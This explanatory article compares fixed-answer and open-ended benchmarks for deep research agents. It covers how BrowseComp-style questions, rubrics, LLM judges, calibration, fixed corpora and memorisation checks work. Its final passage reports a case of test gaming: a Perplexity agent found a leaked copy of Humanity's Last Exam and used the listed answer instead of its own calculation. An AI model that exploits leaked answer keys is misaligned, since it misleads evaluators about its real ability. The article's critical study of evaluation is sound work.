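# Fixed-answer and open-ended benchmarks for deep research agents: what each measures and what each misses

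## What deep research agents do and the two ways of testing them

A deep research agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that repeatedly searches the web, reads pages and decides what to do next before it answers a question or writes a report. Google released one in December 2024. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) describes it as a feature that explores a complex topic and returns its findings as a report. According to Google's current *Deep Research* product page, it can search up to hundreds of websites. OpenAI released its own agent in February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), a run takes 5 to 30 minutes and produces a report with citations "at the level of a research analyst". OpenAI intended it for people who work in finance, science, policy and engineering, and for shoppers choosing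 a car.

Researchers test deep research agents with two kinds of benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. In a fixed-answer benchmark, each question has a short correct answer, or a complete list of correct items, that the benchmark's makers recorded in advance. In an open-ended benchmark, each task is to write a report. Many different reports could satisfy the same request, so the score has to measure quality. The same agent can take both kinds of test, but they measure different parts of its work, which are easier to see by following one run from start to finish.

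### One run, step by step

The agent works in a loop. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a fixed-answer benchmark of 335 questions that depend on recent and obscure facts, describes a fairly simple version in which the model gets a question and three tools. The first sends a query to a search engine and returns up to ten results, each with an address and a snippet of text. The second takes an address and a goal (the information the model is looking for) and returns a summary of the page focused on that goal. The third runs Python code for tasks such as arithmetic.

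The model writes out some reasoning and calls a tool. The surrounding program adds the tool's output to the model's context, the text it can take in at once, and the model reasons again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. If it first reaches 250 steps or fills its context of 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the program inserts a message telling it to answer with what it has.

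Researchers call this alternation of reasoning and tool calls ReAct. Testers choose the limits. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that also involves images, stops its ReAct agents after 25 steps, a tenth of what LiveBrowseComp allows. Some systems divide the loop among several agents, and one HyperBrowseComp setup has a task manager, a coordinator, a researcher and a synthesizer. A score therefore reflects the combination of model, tools and limits, even where a leaderboard lists only the model's name. An agent that writes reports runs the same loop but produces pages of prose instead of a name or a number.

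Surveys divide the loop into slightly different stages. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, list planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in a separate survey also titled *Deep Research*, list query planning, information acquisition, memory management and answer generation. To interpret benchmark scores, it is enough to distinguish three abilities: planning, retrieval and synthesis.

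Planning means splitting a task into steps, choosing what to search next and deciding when to stop. Zhang and colleagues write a plan as a list of subgoals, *P* = [*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ], which the model produces from the question and what it already knows. For each subgoal *s*ᵢ, the model *M* then writes a set of search queries, *Q*ᵢ = *M*(*P*, *s*ᵢ, *E*), where *E* is the evidence gathered so far. Including *E* lets the agent use what it finds on one page to decide what to look for next. In what Shi and colleagues call parallel planning, the agent writes all its sub-questions at the outset, which is fast but doesn't let it adapt in this way. In sequential planning, each step waits for the result of the previous one. Tree-based planning follows several branches and drops the unproductive ones.

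Retrieval is finding and opening the sources that hold the needed information. An agent can plan sensibly and still fail at retrieval. For instance, the right page may rank fortieth when the search tool returns only ten results, or the agent may skip the right link for a more familiar one.

Synthesis means weighing what several sources say and combining it into a reasoned account. Two pages may give different figures for the same market, and the agent has to decide which to believe and how confidently to report it. OpenAI conceded at launch that its agent might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey uncertainty accurately. An agent can fail in both ways even when it has found all the right pages. Synthesis also depends on memory, because a long run collects more text than the model can hold at once, and the agent can't use findings it no longer has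 access to when it writes the report. Shi and colleagues therefore list memory as a separate component.

### A product name and a history of art

One LiveBrowseComp question, whose answer is WorkTime, describes a software product through a series of clues. The product's name comes from a term for a labour metric. An agency whose acronym is also an English question word published a technical report on that metric about three years before a total solar eclipse in North America. The developer is a Canadian vendor with a nest-building bird in its name. The question ends by asking for the exact, case-sensitive name of the product "affected by the vulnerability", although it mentions no vulnerability before that.

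A person can work out some of this without a computer. The agency is the World Health Organization, and the eclipse is presumably the one in April 2024, which would date the report to about 2021. Finding the product requires searching, most likely through public records of software flaws, for a Canadian company with a name that fits.

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *LiveResearchBench*, set a task of the other kind: a comprehensive report on the evolution of artistic styles, from ancient civilisations up to the present, with the date of the test filled in at each run. The report should suit undergraduates and take the form of a formal academic paper. LiveResearchBench has 100 such tasks, each with its own checklist of yes-or-no questions. The sample checklist for this one has six:

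- Does the report cover the major periods from antiquity to the day of the test?
- Does it keep mainly to painting, sculpture and architecture?
- Does it analyse European, East Asian, Islamic and Indigenous American art?
- Does it have the structure, citations and references of an academic report?
- Does it analyse how political, social, religious and technological factors influenced art?
- Does it deal with major artists, techniques, materials and style for each period and region?

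For both tasks a second language model, the judge, does the grading, but it has very different material to work with.

| | The WorkTime question | The artistic-styles report |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent hands in | One product name | A long report with citations |
| What the makers recorded beforehand | The name | The checklist |
| What the judge receives | Question, response, recorded answer | Request, checklist, report |
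| What the judge returns | Right or wrong | 0 or 1 for each checklist item |
| What changes if the test runs a year later | Nothing in the correct answer | The period the report must cover |

Checking the answer "WorkTime" is nearly mechanical, since the grader looks at only one word. A correct answer gets the same mark whether the agent opened the health agency's report, identified the vendor or made a lucky guess. This grading relies on the assumption that hardly anyone finds the right word without doing the whole chain of searches.

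With the art report, the judge can mostly check whether the requested content is present, such as a section on Islamic art. Checking whether that content is accurate is harder. The judge must give 0 if any part of the requested information is missing, incorrect or incomplete, but its prompt contains only the request, the checklist and the report. If the report puts a mosque in the wrong century, the judge can catch the error only from what it learned in training.

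The wording of the items is also open to interpretation. No artist's name survives for much ancient and Indigenous American art, so a strict judge could fail every accurate report on the last item, while a lenient one could pass a thin survey. Wang and colleagues grade six qualities, including coverage, depth of analysis, and whether the cited pages support the claims.

### Key, rubric and judge

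An answer key is the correct answer that the makers of a fixed-answer benchmark record in advance. A rubric is the list of criteria, often weighted, against which a judge marks one report. The six questions on art history are a simple unweighted rubric. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training agents with such criteria, explains that rubrics are used because they break the quality of an open-ended answer into parts that a judge can check. Wang and colleagues had also tried asking for a single overall rating, but dropped it because a judge that had formed a good general impression rarely examined the report in detail.

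Some rubrics are close to answer keys, except that the judge has to find each answer in the report's prose. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) includes results on one example, DeepResearch Bench II, a report benchmark with 9,430 criteria. An agent's report meets a criterion only if it contains the required fact or inference, and it must explicitly match any number the criterion includes.

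Fixed-answer benchmarks usually need a judge too, but only to decide whether two short strings mean the same thing. If the key is "WorkTime" and the agent writes "the affected product is WorkTime", a program that compares the two letter by letter will mark the answer wrong. The LiveBrowseComp judge, an open OpenAI model named GPT-OSS, extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the key. It may accept abbreviations, aliases and small numerical differences, but its instructions forbid it to solve the problem itself or argue for any other answer. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart, uses GPT-5.4-mini, one of the smaller commercial models, for the same job, which suggests that the testers think it requires little ability.

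Even here, the judge has a little discretion. The WorkTime question requires a case-sensitive name, but the judge is instructed to look only for meaningful differences, so it could mark "Worktime" as either right or wrong.

Testers can also score answers without a judge. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark for AI assistants, scored answers by a near-exact string match. This required every agent to follow formatting rules: no commas inside numbers, no articles, no abbreviations, and no units unless the question specified them. One sample answer is "White; 5876", an astronaut's surname and the number of minutes he spent in space.

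An answer key makes scoring precise, but it limits which questions a benchmark can include. Each question must have one short answer that informed people would not dispute, and few questions that people commission reports to answer have one.

### From short answers to reports

Mialon and colleagues knew of this trade-off in 2023 and chose fixed answers. They argued that people cannot feasibly grade very long or specialised output, and that a language model used as a grader has to be stronger than the model under test and has biases of its own, such as preferring whichever option it sees first. People scored 92% on the 466 questions in their benchmark, GAIA, while GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, kept the short answers but made them much harder to find. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, describe BrowseComp's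 1,266 questions as deliberately difficult for both people and models, with concise answers that are simple to verify. By then, companies were selling agents that wrote reports, which the public tests did not cover. When OpenAI launched its agent, it published benchmark results of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of over 3,000 multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and an average of 67.4% on GAIA. It had only an internal evaluation for longer expert tasks. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced 100 report tasks in 22 fields in *DeepResearch Bench*. They argued that the report is the main thing anyone can assess, because an agent's reasoning and searching are hidden from outsiders, and that a definitive answer to a complex research question is almost impossible to establish.

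The argument that reports need their own tests has since become common. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for reports that draw on images as well as text, is based on it. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) argues that the companies selling these agents have moved faster than the people evaluating them, and that many tests still treat research as question answering when a client needs a structured document to base a decision on. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) criticized report benchmarks because each uses its own subjective measures, with no common standard.

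Grading whole reports has revealed shallow analysis, a weakness that a one-word answer would not expose. Wang and colleagues tested 17 systems in 2025 and concluded that most were "deep searchers, not deep researchers". Grok-4 Heavy Deep Research had the highest coverage score, 89.3 out of 100, but judges found its analysis only about as deep as a baseline system's.

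## Writing and scoring questions with one short answer

The writer of a fixed-answer question starts with the answer and makes up a description that leads to it only after a lot of searching. BrowseComp is the best-known collection of such questions. Two later papers describe how its makers wrote them, and both adapt the benchmark. Chen and colleagues rebuilt it around a stored set of documents. Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025), in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, cut it down to a size that university laboratories could afford to run.

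### From a known answer to a hard question

BrowseComp's writers picked an object, such as a person, a place or a television series, chose several properties that together fit only that object, and asked for the object. One question that Allabadi and colleagues reproduce asks for a short-lived 1990s television series with one actor who was born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father had spent over thirty years in law enforcement.

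Each of these clues fits many series on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 series ran in that decade and that each clue about the cast fits one in twenty. The first clue leaves 250 series and the second about 12. After the third, you would expect less than one series to remain besides the intended one. An agent can't simply filter this way, though, because no website is likely to list series by the jobs of the actors' fathers. It has to guess at candidates, look up casts, read biographies, and start again when a candidate fails. Checking a proposed title is much quicker because it means looking up one cast and confirming a few facts. Grading is easier still because the grader only has to compare the answer with the correct title.

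Next, the writer has to make sure that the question is hard. The writer can first paste the clues into a search engine to see whether the answer comes up. BrowseComp's writers also made sure that another person couldn't answer within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT (with and without browsing) and an early version of OpenAI's research agent all failed. However, a question with a wrong recorded answer also passes these checks, because no person or model will match that answer.

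The writer knows that the intended answer fits the clues, but proving that no other answer does would mean going through every candidate. In the invented example, the three cast clues leave 0.6 accidental matches on average. If half of all series were short-lived, the last clue would cut that to 0.3, which still leaves roughly one chance in four that another series fits. A careful writer can add another clue, or check whether any of the wrong answers that people and models gave also fits the clues.

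Some BrowseComp questions are faulty. Chen and colleagues removed 13 because the answer was ambiguous or was not the only one. One of these asks for the username of the person who wrote a story on an internet forum, but three usernames share the credit. They also found a question about a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were two people with the same name.

### Matching answers and measuring confidence

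A BrowseComp agent gives an explanation, an exact answer, and its confidence in that answer as a percentage. The judge compares the exact answer with the recorded one, as in LiveBrowseComp, and must mark anything ambiguous as wrong. Accuracy is the share of questions it marks correct.

BrowseComp testers don't all use the same judge or the same questions. Allabadi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, and Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *BrowseMaster* (2025), which presents a planner-executor agent, used a smaller model, xVerify-9B, and tested on 200 randomly chosen questions to save on search costs. Published scores can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the agents.

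An agent can also lose points for how it formats its answer. Allabadi and colleagues built BrowseComp-Small from 120 BrowseComp questions, half for developing an agent and half for testing it. Anthropic's and Google's research products both scored 0% on the 60 test questions. Both often wrote long reports instead of concise answers, which the scoring penalises, so the zeros are weak evidence about how well the products searched. Allabadi and colleagues' own agent, which they designed for this format, answered 6 of the 60 correctly with a much smaller model. On a subset of 20 questions, removing the component that formats and checks its final answer reduced its correct answers from 5 to none. Removing its ability to split up questions reduced them to one, as did removing its ability to revise its plan. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that formatting matters about as much as planning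 for this kind of agent.

The agent's stated confidence can also be used to measure calibration error, the gap between how often an agent expects to be right and how often it is right. The tester groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose an agent answers 20 questions. It states 90% confidence on ten and gets six right, a gap of 30 points. It states 50% on the other ten and gets four right, a gap of 10 points. The plain average of the gaps is 20 points. Chen and colleagues instead use the root mean square, √((30² + 10²) / 2) ≈ 22 points, which gives large gaps more weight. They follow the method of Humanity's Last Exam, a question set that OpenAI also used when it launched its agent.

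An agent can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it states 50% confidence on each of 20 questions and gets ten right, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Under the scoring instructions, the judge records 100% confidence when an agent states none, which makes that agent look overconfident.

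Even so, calibration error can differ widely between agents with similar accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 answered 36.1% and 35.4% of questions correctly with the same search tool, but their calibration errors were 12.8% and 54.7%. An agent that is right about a third of the time can have an error as large as GPT-4.1's only if it is badly overconfident.

### The live web or a fixed corpus

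BrowseComp lets agents search the live web, as they would in real use. But pages change or disappear, and search companies don't disclose how they rank results. Agents tested in different months, or with different search engines, are not searching the same collection of pages. A tester who sees a wrong answer may not know whether the agent searched badly or the search engine never returned the right page.

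A fixed corpus, a stored collection of documents that replaces the live web, removes much of this uncertainty. To build one for BrowseComp, Chen and colleagues first had to find the pages behind each answer, because the benchmark contains only questions and answers. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked for a table of clues, web addresses and supporting text. It returned nothing usable for 124 questions. They dropped another 137 because at least one page failed to download, in some cases because o3 had invented the address.

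Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours on the remaining 1,005 questions. They had to mark the passage that justified each clue and confirm that the documents together answered the whole question. If o3's pages were not enough, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. 830 questions passed. The students also marked which documents contain the answer itself, even indirectly. For example, if the answer is that an author has seven publications, the author's publication list counts even if the number 7 doesn't appear on it.

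The corpus also needed misleading near-matches, because without them the evidence would have been too easy to find. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for those, and kept up to 100 results for each. For the television question, these searches might return pages about other actors from Tennessee. The benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, has 100,195 documents. Each question has, on average, 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which contain the answer, and about 76 near-matches.

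This control limits which questions can be used. Chen and colleagues left out 42 questions that required distances from Google Maps, because a stored copy of a map page is a poor substitute for the map. The 830 questions also include only those for which o3 and the students could assemble the evidence, so scores on BrowseComp-Plus and BrowseComp aren't directly comparable.

A more serious objection is that the corpus is too small. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* that using only 100,195 documents makes the central problem of search easier, which is to rank the right page above millions of plausible wrong ones. Their alternative, BrowseComp-Wikipedia, pairs 232 BrowseComp questions that can be answered from English Wikipedia with an index of 25.6 million documents. Their own system found a page with the answer in its first 100 results for only 36%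 of the questions.

Chen and colleagues had anticipated the objection and tested a corpus almost a hundred times as large, with 9.8 million documents. The score of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the better of two search tools, but that tool still outperformed the other. This is only partly reassuring, because they tested just two agents on the larger corpus, both very weak, and the added pages came from a general collection rather than from searches for near-matches. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) later tested agents on a corpus of 553 million documents, but with only 57 questions.

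Scores can also differ between tests that use the same corpus. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Chen and colleagues' tests with the same model, search tool and documents, and got an accuracy of 42.1%, up from 34.6% in the original. They link the improvement to newer versions of vLLM, the software that runs the model. They also tested GPT-5.2 with a limit of 100 steps per question. It hit the limit on 354 of the 830 questions, which counted as wrong, and its overall accuracy was 45.1%. It answered about 79% of the questions it finished correctly.

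### Swapping the retriever, then the model

With a fixed corpus, a tester can change the retriever (the program that ranks documents for each query) without changing the model. Chen and colleagues compared two retrievers. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of the five highest-ranked documents. Evidence recall is the share of a question's evidence documents that the agent's searches returned over the whole run.

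| Model | Accuracy, BM25 → Qwen3 | Evidence recall, BM25 → Qwen3 | Searches per question, BM25 → Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% → 70.1% | 61.7% → 79.0% | 23.2 → 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% → 63.5% | 56.6% → 73.2% | 25.9 → 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% → 36.1% | 23.0% → 50.8% | 11.2 → 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% → 35.4% | 16.4% → 36.9% | 10.4 → 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% → 10.4% | 3.1% → 7.8% | 0.9 → 0.9 |

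The neural retriever raised accuracy by 14 points for GPT-5 and by about 21 for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. The four stronger models also needed one or two fewer searches with it. Changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the retriever. With the neural retriever, GPT-5's accuracy was 60 points higher than Qwen3-32B's. GPT-5 searched about 22 times per question, while Qwen3-32B often didn't search at all, despite instructions to do so.

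Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 answered almost the same share of questions, but Opus 4 had higher evidence recall. Its searches returned half of the evidence, while GPT-4.1's returned just over a third. Opus 4 was apparently better at finding pages and worse at using them to reach the answer. Evidence recall counts only the documents that the students recorded, so an agent that reaches the answer through other pages gets no credit for them.

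In another test, Chen and colleagues skipped the search and gave the models all the evidence documents. GPT-4.1 then answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.3%, and the gap between them shrank from 25 points to 10. So even a weak agent can usually work out the answer once it has the right pages, and most of the difficulty is in finding those pages.

The comparison of the two retrievers has not held up as well. Meng and colleagues found that BM25 did badly largely because of its settings. In the version of the formula that Yang and colleagues give, each query word adds this to a document's score:

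*w* · *f* / (*f* + *k*₁(1 − *b* + *bL*))

Here *w* is larger for rarer words, *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and *L* is the document's length divided by the average length. The constant *k*₁ controls how much repeated words count, and *b* controls the penalty for length. Chen and colleagues used the default values, *k*₁ = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4. If an average-length page contains a word once and a page four times as long contains it four times, the word is equally common in both, but the longer page scores 0.67*w* and the shorter one 0.53*w*. With *b* = 1 they would tie. The documents in BrowseComp-Plus average more than 5,000 words, and long pages could easily outrank better ones as a result.

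Meng and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Its accuracy with BM25 was 25.9% at the default settings and 51.3% when BM25 indexed only the beginning of each document, compared with 42.1% with the neural retriever. BM25 probably did better with the shorter index because agents, like experienced web searchers, write queries with keywords and quoted phrases, which suit a formula that matches words. When Meng and colleagues split the documents into short passages and added a second model to re-order BM25's results, the agent reached 68.9%, close to GPT-5's 70.1% in the original experiment.

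Chen and colleagues' ranking of the two retrievers doesn't hold up, but their broader finding that better retrieval raises accuracy still does, and even looks stronger. A table that compares models tested with different search tools can be badly misleading, because a good search tool can nearly make up the difference between a small open model and GPT-5.

### What one short answer leaves out

As with the WorkTime question, a lucky guess gets the same mark as an answer found through a complete chain of searches. An agent that works out the whole cast but names the wrong series gets nothing. "Unknown" also counts as wrong, so if accuracy is the only score, guessing is always the better choice. Calibration error discourages this a little, since an agent has to state low confidence in its guesses to keep the error down.

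Citations don't count toward accuracy either, so an agent could cite nothing and get the same score. A fixed corpus lets testers measure citations separately. With the neural retriever, 83% of the documents GPT-5 cited were among the recorded evidence, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5 cited 62% of the available evidence, and GPT-4.1 cited 28%.

Requiring an undisputed answer also limits what these questions can test. Question writers avoid facts on which good sources disagree, and checkers remove any that remain. An agent can therefore get a perfect score without having to report that two sources conflict or that the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion. The format also excludes questions of judgement, such as whether a company should enter a market. Questions with several correct answers need a different kind of scoring that checks a whole list.

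Jason Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their benchmark, BrowseComp, avoids long answers and ambiguous requests. They argued that persistence and creativity in finding information are a core ability worth measuring separately. They compared BrowseComp to programming contests, which are an incomplete but useful test of software developers.

The later experiments mostly support them. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35% to 93% when it no longer had to search, so BrowseComp does largely isolate search. Persistence also helps. When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to high, its searches per question rose from about 2 to 24 and its accuracy from 13.4% to 34.6%. But the conditions unusually favour persistence, because the agent knows that an answer exists and can recognise it when every clue fits. Someone researching a market or a disease gets no such signal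 and has to judge when further searching is no longer worthwhile.

### How much room is left

OpenAI's research agent scored 51.5% on BrowseComp in early 2025, when it used the most computation. The best scores are now above 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model in September 2026, lists these results, each the model's best at any effort setting:

| Model | BrowseComp accuracy |
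|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |

In June, R&D World (2026) had listed an even higher score of 93.3% for Claude Mythos 5 with several agents working together, and 88.0% for a single agent, drawing on Anthropic's own documentation. Both companies have since released newer models, which they presented in November in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

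A model that scores 91.5% misses about 108 of the 1,266 questions, and one that scores 93.3% misses about 85. Not all of these are real failures, because some recorded answers are wrong or are only one of several that fit. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by 1.1 points, or about 14 questions, which is close to the 13 that Chen and colleagues removed for ambiguity alone. Differences that small can't show which model searches better, even before allowing for chance and for answers that a model remembers or finds in leaked copies of the test. The arrangement of the agents now matters more. Going from one agent to several added 5.3 points for Claude Mythos 5, which is more than the spread among the four models in OpenAI's table.

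## Checking that a short-answer question really requires search

A BrowseComp score above 90% is evidence of good searching only if the agent found its answers by searching. The model may instead know an answer from its training, or the agent may come across a copy of the question and its answer during the run. *LiveBrowseComp*, published in May 2026, presents three checks for reliance on the model's own knowledge and adds new questions meant to prevent it.

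### Removing the tools

The first check is to ask the questions without search tools, so that any correct answer has to come from the model itself. The result is called a closed-book score. Six models each had four attempts at every question in BrowseComp, GAIA, Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp. A question counted as solved if at least one attempt was right, a measure called pass@4. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the lowest score was 20.4%. MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% on BrowseComp, Seed 2.0 reached 50.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, and Kimi-K2.6 reached 62.0% on BrowseComp-ZH.

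Pass@4 is generous because it requires only one correct answer in four attempts. Average accuracy over the four attempts, or avg@4, is closer to what someone who asks once would get. MiniMax M2.5's avg@4 could be anywhere from 11.1%, if it got each solved question right only once, to 44.5%, the same as its pass@4, if it got them right every time. The prompt also told the models to make their "best educated guess" when unsure, so the share of questions the model can answer reliably without guessing may be far below 44.5%.

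Closed-book scores also vary widely between models. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) asked models BrowseComp questions in a single turn with no web access. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% correctly, while open models built on Alibaba's fairly small Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. GPT-5.5 therefore has a large advantage on BrowseComp that doesn't come from searching.

The check is most useful when the tester also runs the same model with its tools. On BrowseComp, search added 28.5 points to MiniMax M2.5's pass@4 and 49.4 points to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, bringing them to 73.0% and 69.8%. The totals are close, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro got far more of its score from searching. The raw gain slightly understates how much search helped MiniMax M2.5, because it had fewer questions left to solve. Search solved about 51% of the questions MiniMax M2.5 had missed without it, and 62% of those DeepSeek-V4-Pro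 had missed.

On Humanity's Last Exam, search added only 5.8 points for MiniMax M2.5, 8.0 for Seed 2.0 and 9.0 for Kimi-K2.6, so for these models the test mostly measures knowledge and reasoning. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a clearer case. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found in *Search-Time Data Contamination* that turning search off barely changed the scores of three Perplexity agents, so GPQA hardly measures how well they search.

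A correct closed-book answer doesn't prove that the benchmark leaked into the training data. BrowseComp's questions are based on public web pages, and a model trained on those pages can sometimes put the clues together without having seen the question. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls this derivative contamination. Keeping the questions secret can't prevent it, because the source pages are already public.

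### Removing the evidence

The second check lets the agents search as before but removes the documents that support the right answer. It needs a fixed corpus in which someone has marked the evidence for each question, so the team used BrowseComp-Plus. They deleted all the supporting documents from the index and kept the near-matches and the irrelevant documents.

Agents that rely on evidence should score low when it is removed, but surprisingly, they did worse than with no tools at all. Pass@4 averaged 26.1% closed-book and 6.2% with the evidence removed. MiniMax M2.5, the strongest closed-book model, fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. The models could produce many of the right answers from memory but mostly stopped giving them after searching.

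The team concludes that agents guess from memory and use search mainly to confirm the guess, so they struggle when they can't confirm it. The team calls this intrinsic knowledge dependence. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out two others.

One possible explanation for agents scoring below their closed-book score is that the remaining documents misled them. With the evidence removed, BrowseComp-Plus still contains many near-matches that support wrong answers. An agent that drops a correct hunch because several documents partly support another candidate is doing roughly what a researcher should do, but it loses the point. The drop therefore measures how easily misleading pages distract an agent, as well as how much it depends on memory.

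The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt asked for a guess, while the default search prompt told models to note uncertainty and avoid "unsupported speculation". An agent that followed the search prompt, found nothing and said so would score zero.

Anyone repeating the check can separate these explanations with little extra work by using the same prompt in both conditions and counting refusals separately from wrong answers. A third condition, in which the search tool returns only irrelevant documents, would show how much of the damage comes from the near-matches.

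### Tracing the queries

The third check uses the trace, the full record of an agent's reasoning, searches and page reads. For each search query, the team looked for where its key information first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. In later rounds, this share passed 60%.

This isn't necessarily a fault. In the WorkTime question, an agent can work out from the acronym clue alone that the agency is the World Health Organization. Searching for that agency's reports would then be a good move, even though the search would count as coming from the model. BrowseComp-style questions also force agents to guess candidates. The rise in later rounds is more worrying, because by then the agent has more retrieved material to follow up.

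The team also measured how often agents used supporting evidence after retrieving it. They counted evidence as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rates ranged from 24.7% for GLM 5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. Some of the unused evidence may have repeated what the agent already had, but rates this low suggest agents often overlook useful pages.

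### Questions about the last 90 days

The team then wrote questions that models were unlikely to answer correctly from memory. Each of LiveBrowseComp's 335 questions depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the team built the benchmark. They started from public databases of news events, films, video games, software flaws, sports matches and earthquakes. They filtered out famous events, which companies can add to a model within days through further training, and figures that were still changing, such as box-office totals.

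One question asks for an art film about diaspora and the search for home. The director also plays the lead, and one of the film's two production companies is named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026.

Reviewers dropped a question if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes, or if older pages could replace all the recent ones. To look for other correct answers, the team had four models attempt each question eight times with search tools. People then checked whether any answer that differed from the intended one fitted every clue. This search is more systematic than a question writer can manage alone.

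All the models scored below 2% closed-book. To find out whether the new questions were harder, the team had people who hadn't written any of them try both sets, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. Agents did much worse on the new set. The table shows the six models that also took the evidence-removal check.

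| Model | Closed-book on BrowseComp-Plus (pass@4) | BrowseComp with search (avg@4) | LiveBrowseComp with search (avg@4) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

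Across the 11 models tested, the drop ranged from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0. The paper's abstract gives a range of 25 to 40 points, but the drops for both DeepSeek models were smaller than that.

LiveBrowseComp attributes the drop in scores to agents no longer being able to use memory as a shortcut. The traces offer some support for this. On BrowseComp, agents finished a cluster of questions in very few steps, as if confirming an answer they already suspected, and this cluster largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp. But if memory were the whole explanation, the models with the highest closed-book scores should have lost the most, and GLM 5.1 lost slightly more than MiniMax M2.5 even though its closed-book score was about half as high.

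Pang and colleagues' results make the same difficulty more obvious. When they ran both benchmarks in a single setup, small models' scores also fell, by 22.7 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 30.3 for their own Glasseeker-9B. Neither is among the models they tested closed-book, but similar small models answered only 1.5% of BrowseComp from memory, so remembered answers can hardly explain a 30-point drop in a model of that size. Partial knowledge may explain some of it, since a model can recognise a promising candidate without being able to name it unprompted. Recent and obscure pages may also be harder to reach through the search services that agents use. The LiveBrowseComp team used only one service and lists this as a limitation.

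The claim that the new questions change the ranking of models is weaker still. The reported Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, was 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH and 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. With 11 models, one unusual result can produce such a gap. DeepSeek v3.2 came last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Without it, the published scores give BrowseComp a correlation of 0.92 with LiveBrowseComp and 0.86 with BrowseComp-ZH, so the BrowseComp ranking of the other ten models matches the LiveBrowseComp ranking at least as closely as it matches the BrowseComp-ZH one.

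The agent's setup can also affect the score as much as the choice of model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 38.3% on LiveBrowseComp in the original tests and 48.1% in Pang and colleagues' tests. That gap of almost 10 points is about as large as the spread among the seven open models in the original tests.

### Finding the answer key on the web

Writing new questions doesn't stop an agent from finding the answer key online. Han and colleagues named this problem search-time contamination. They recorded every page that Perplexity's agents retrieved while answering questions from older benchmarks. For about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one run, the agent used the listed answer instead of its own calculation.

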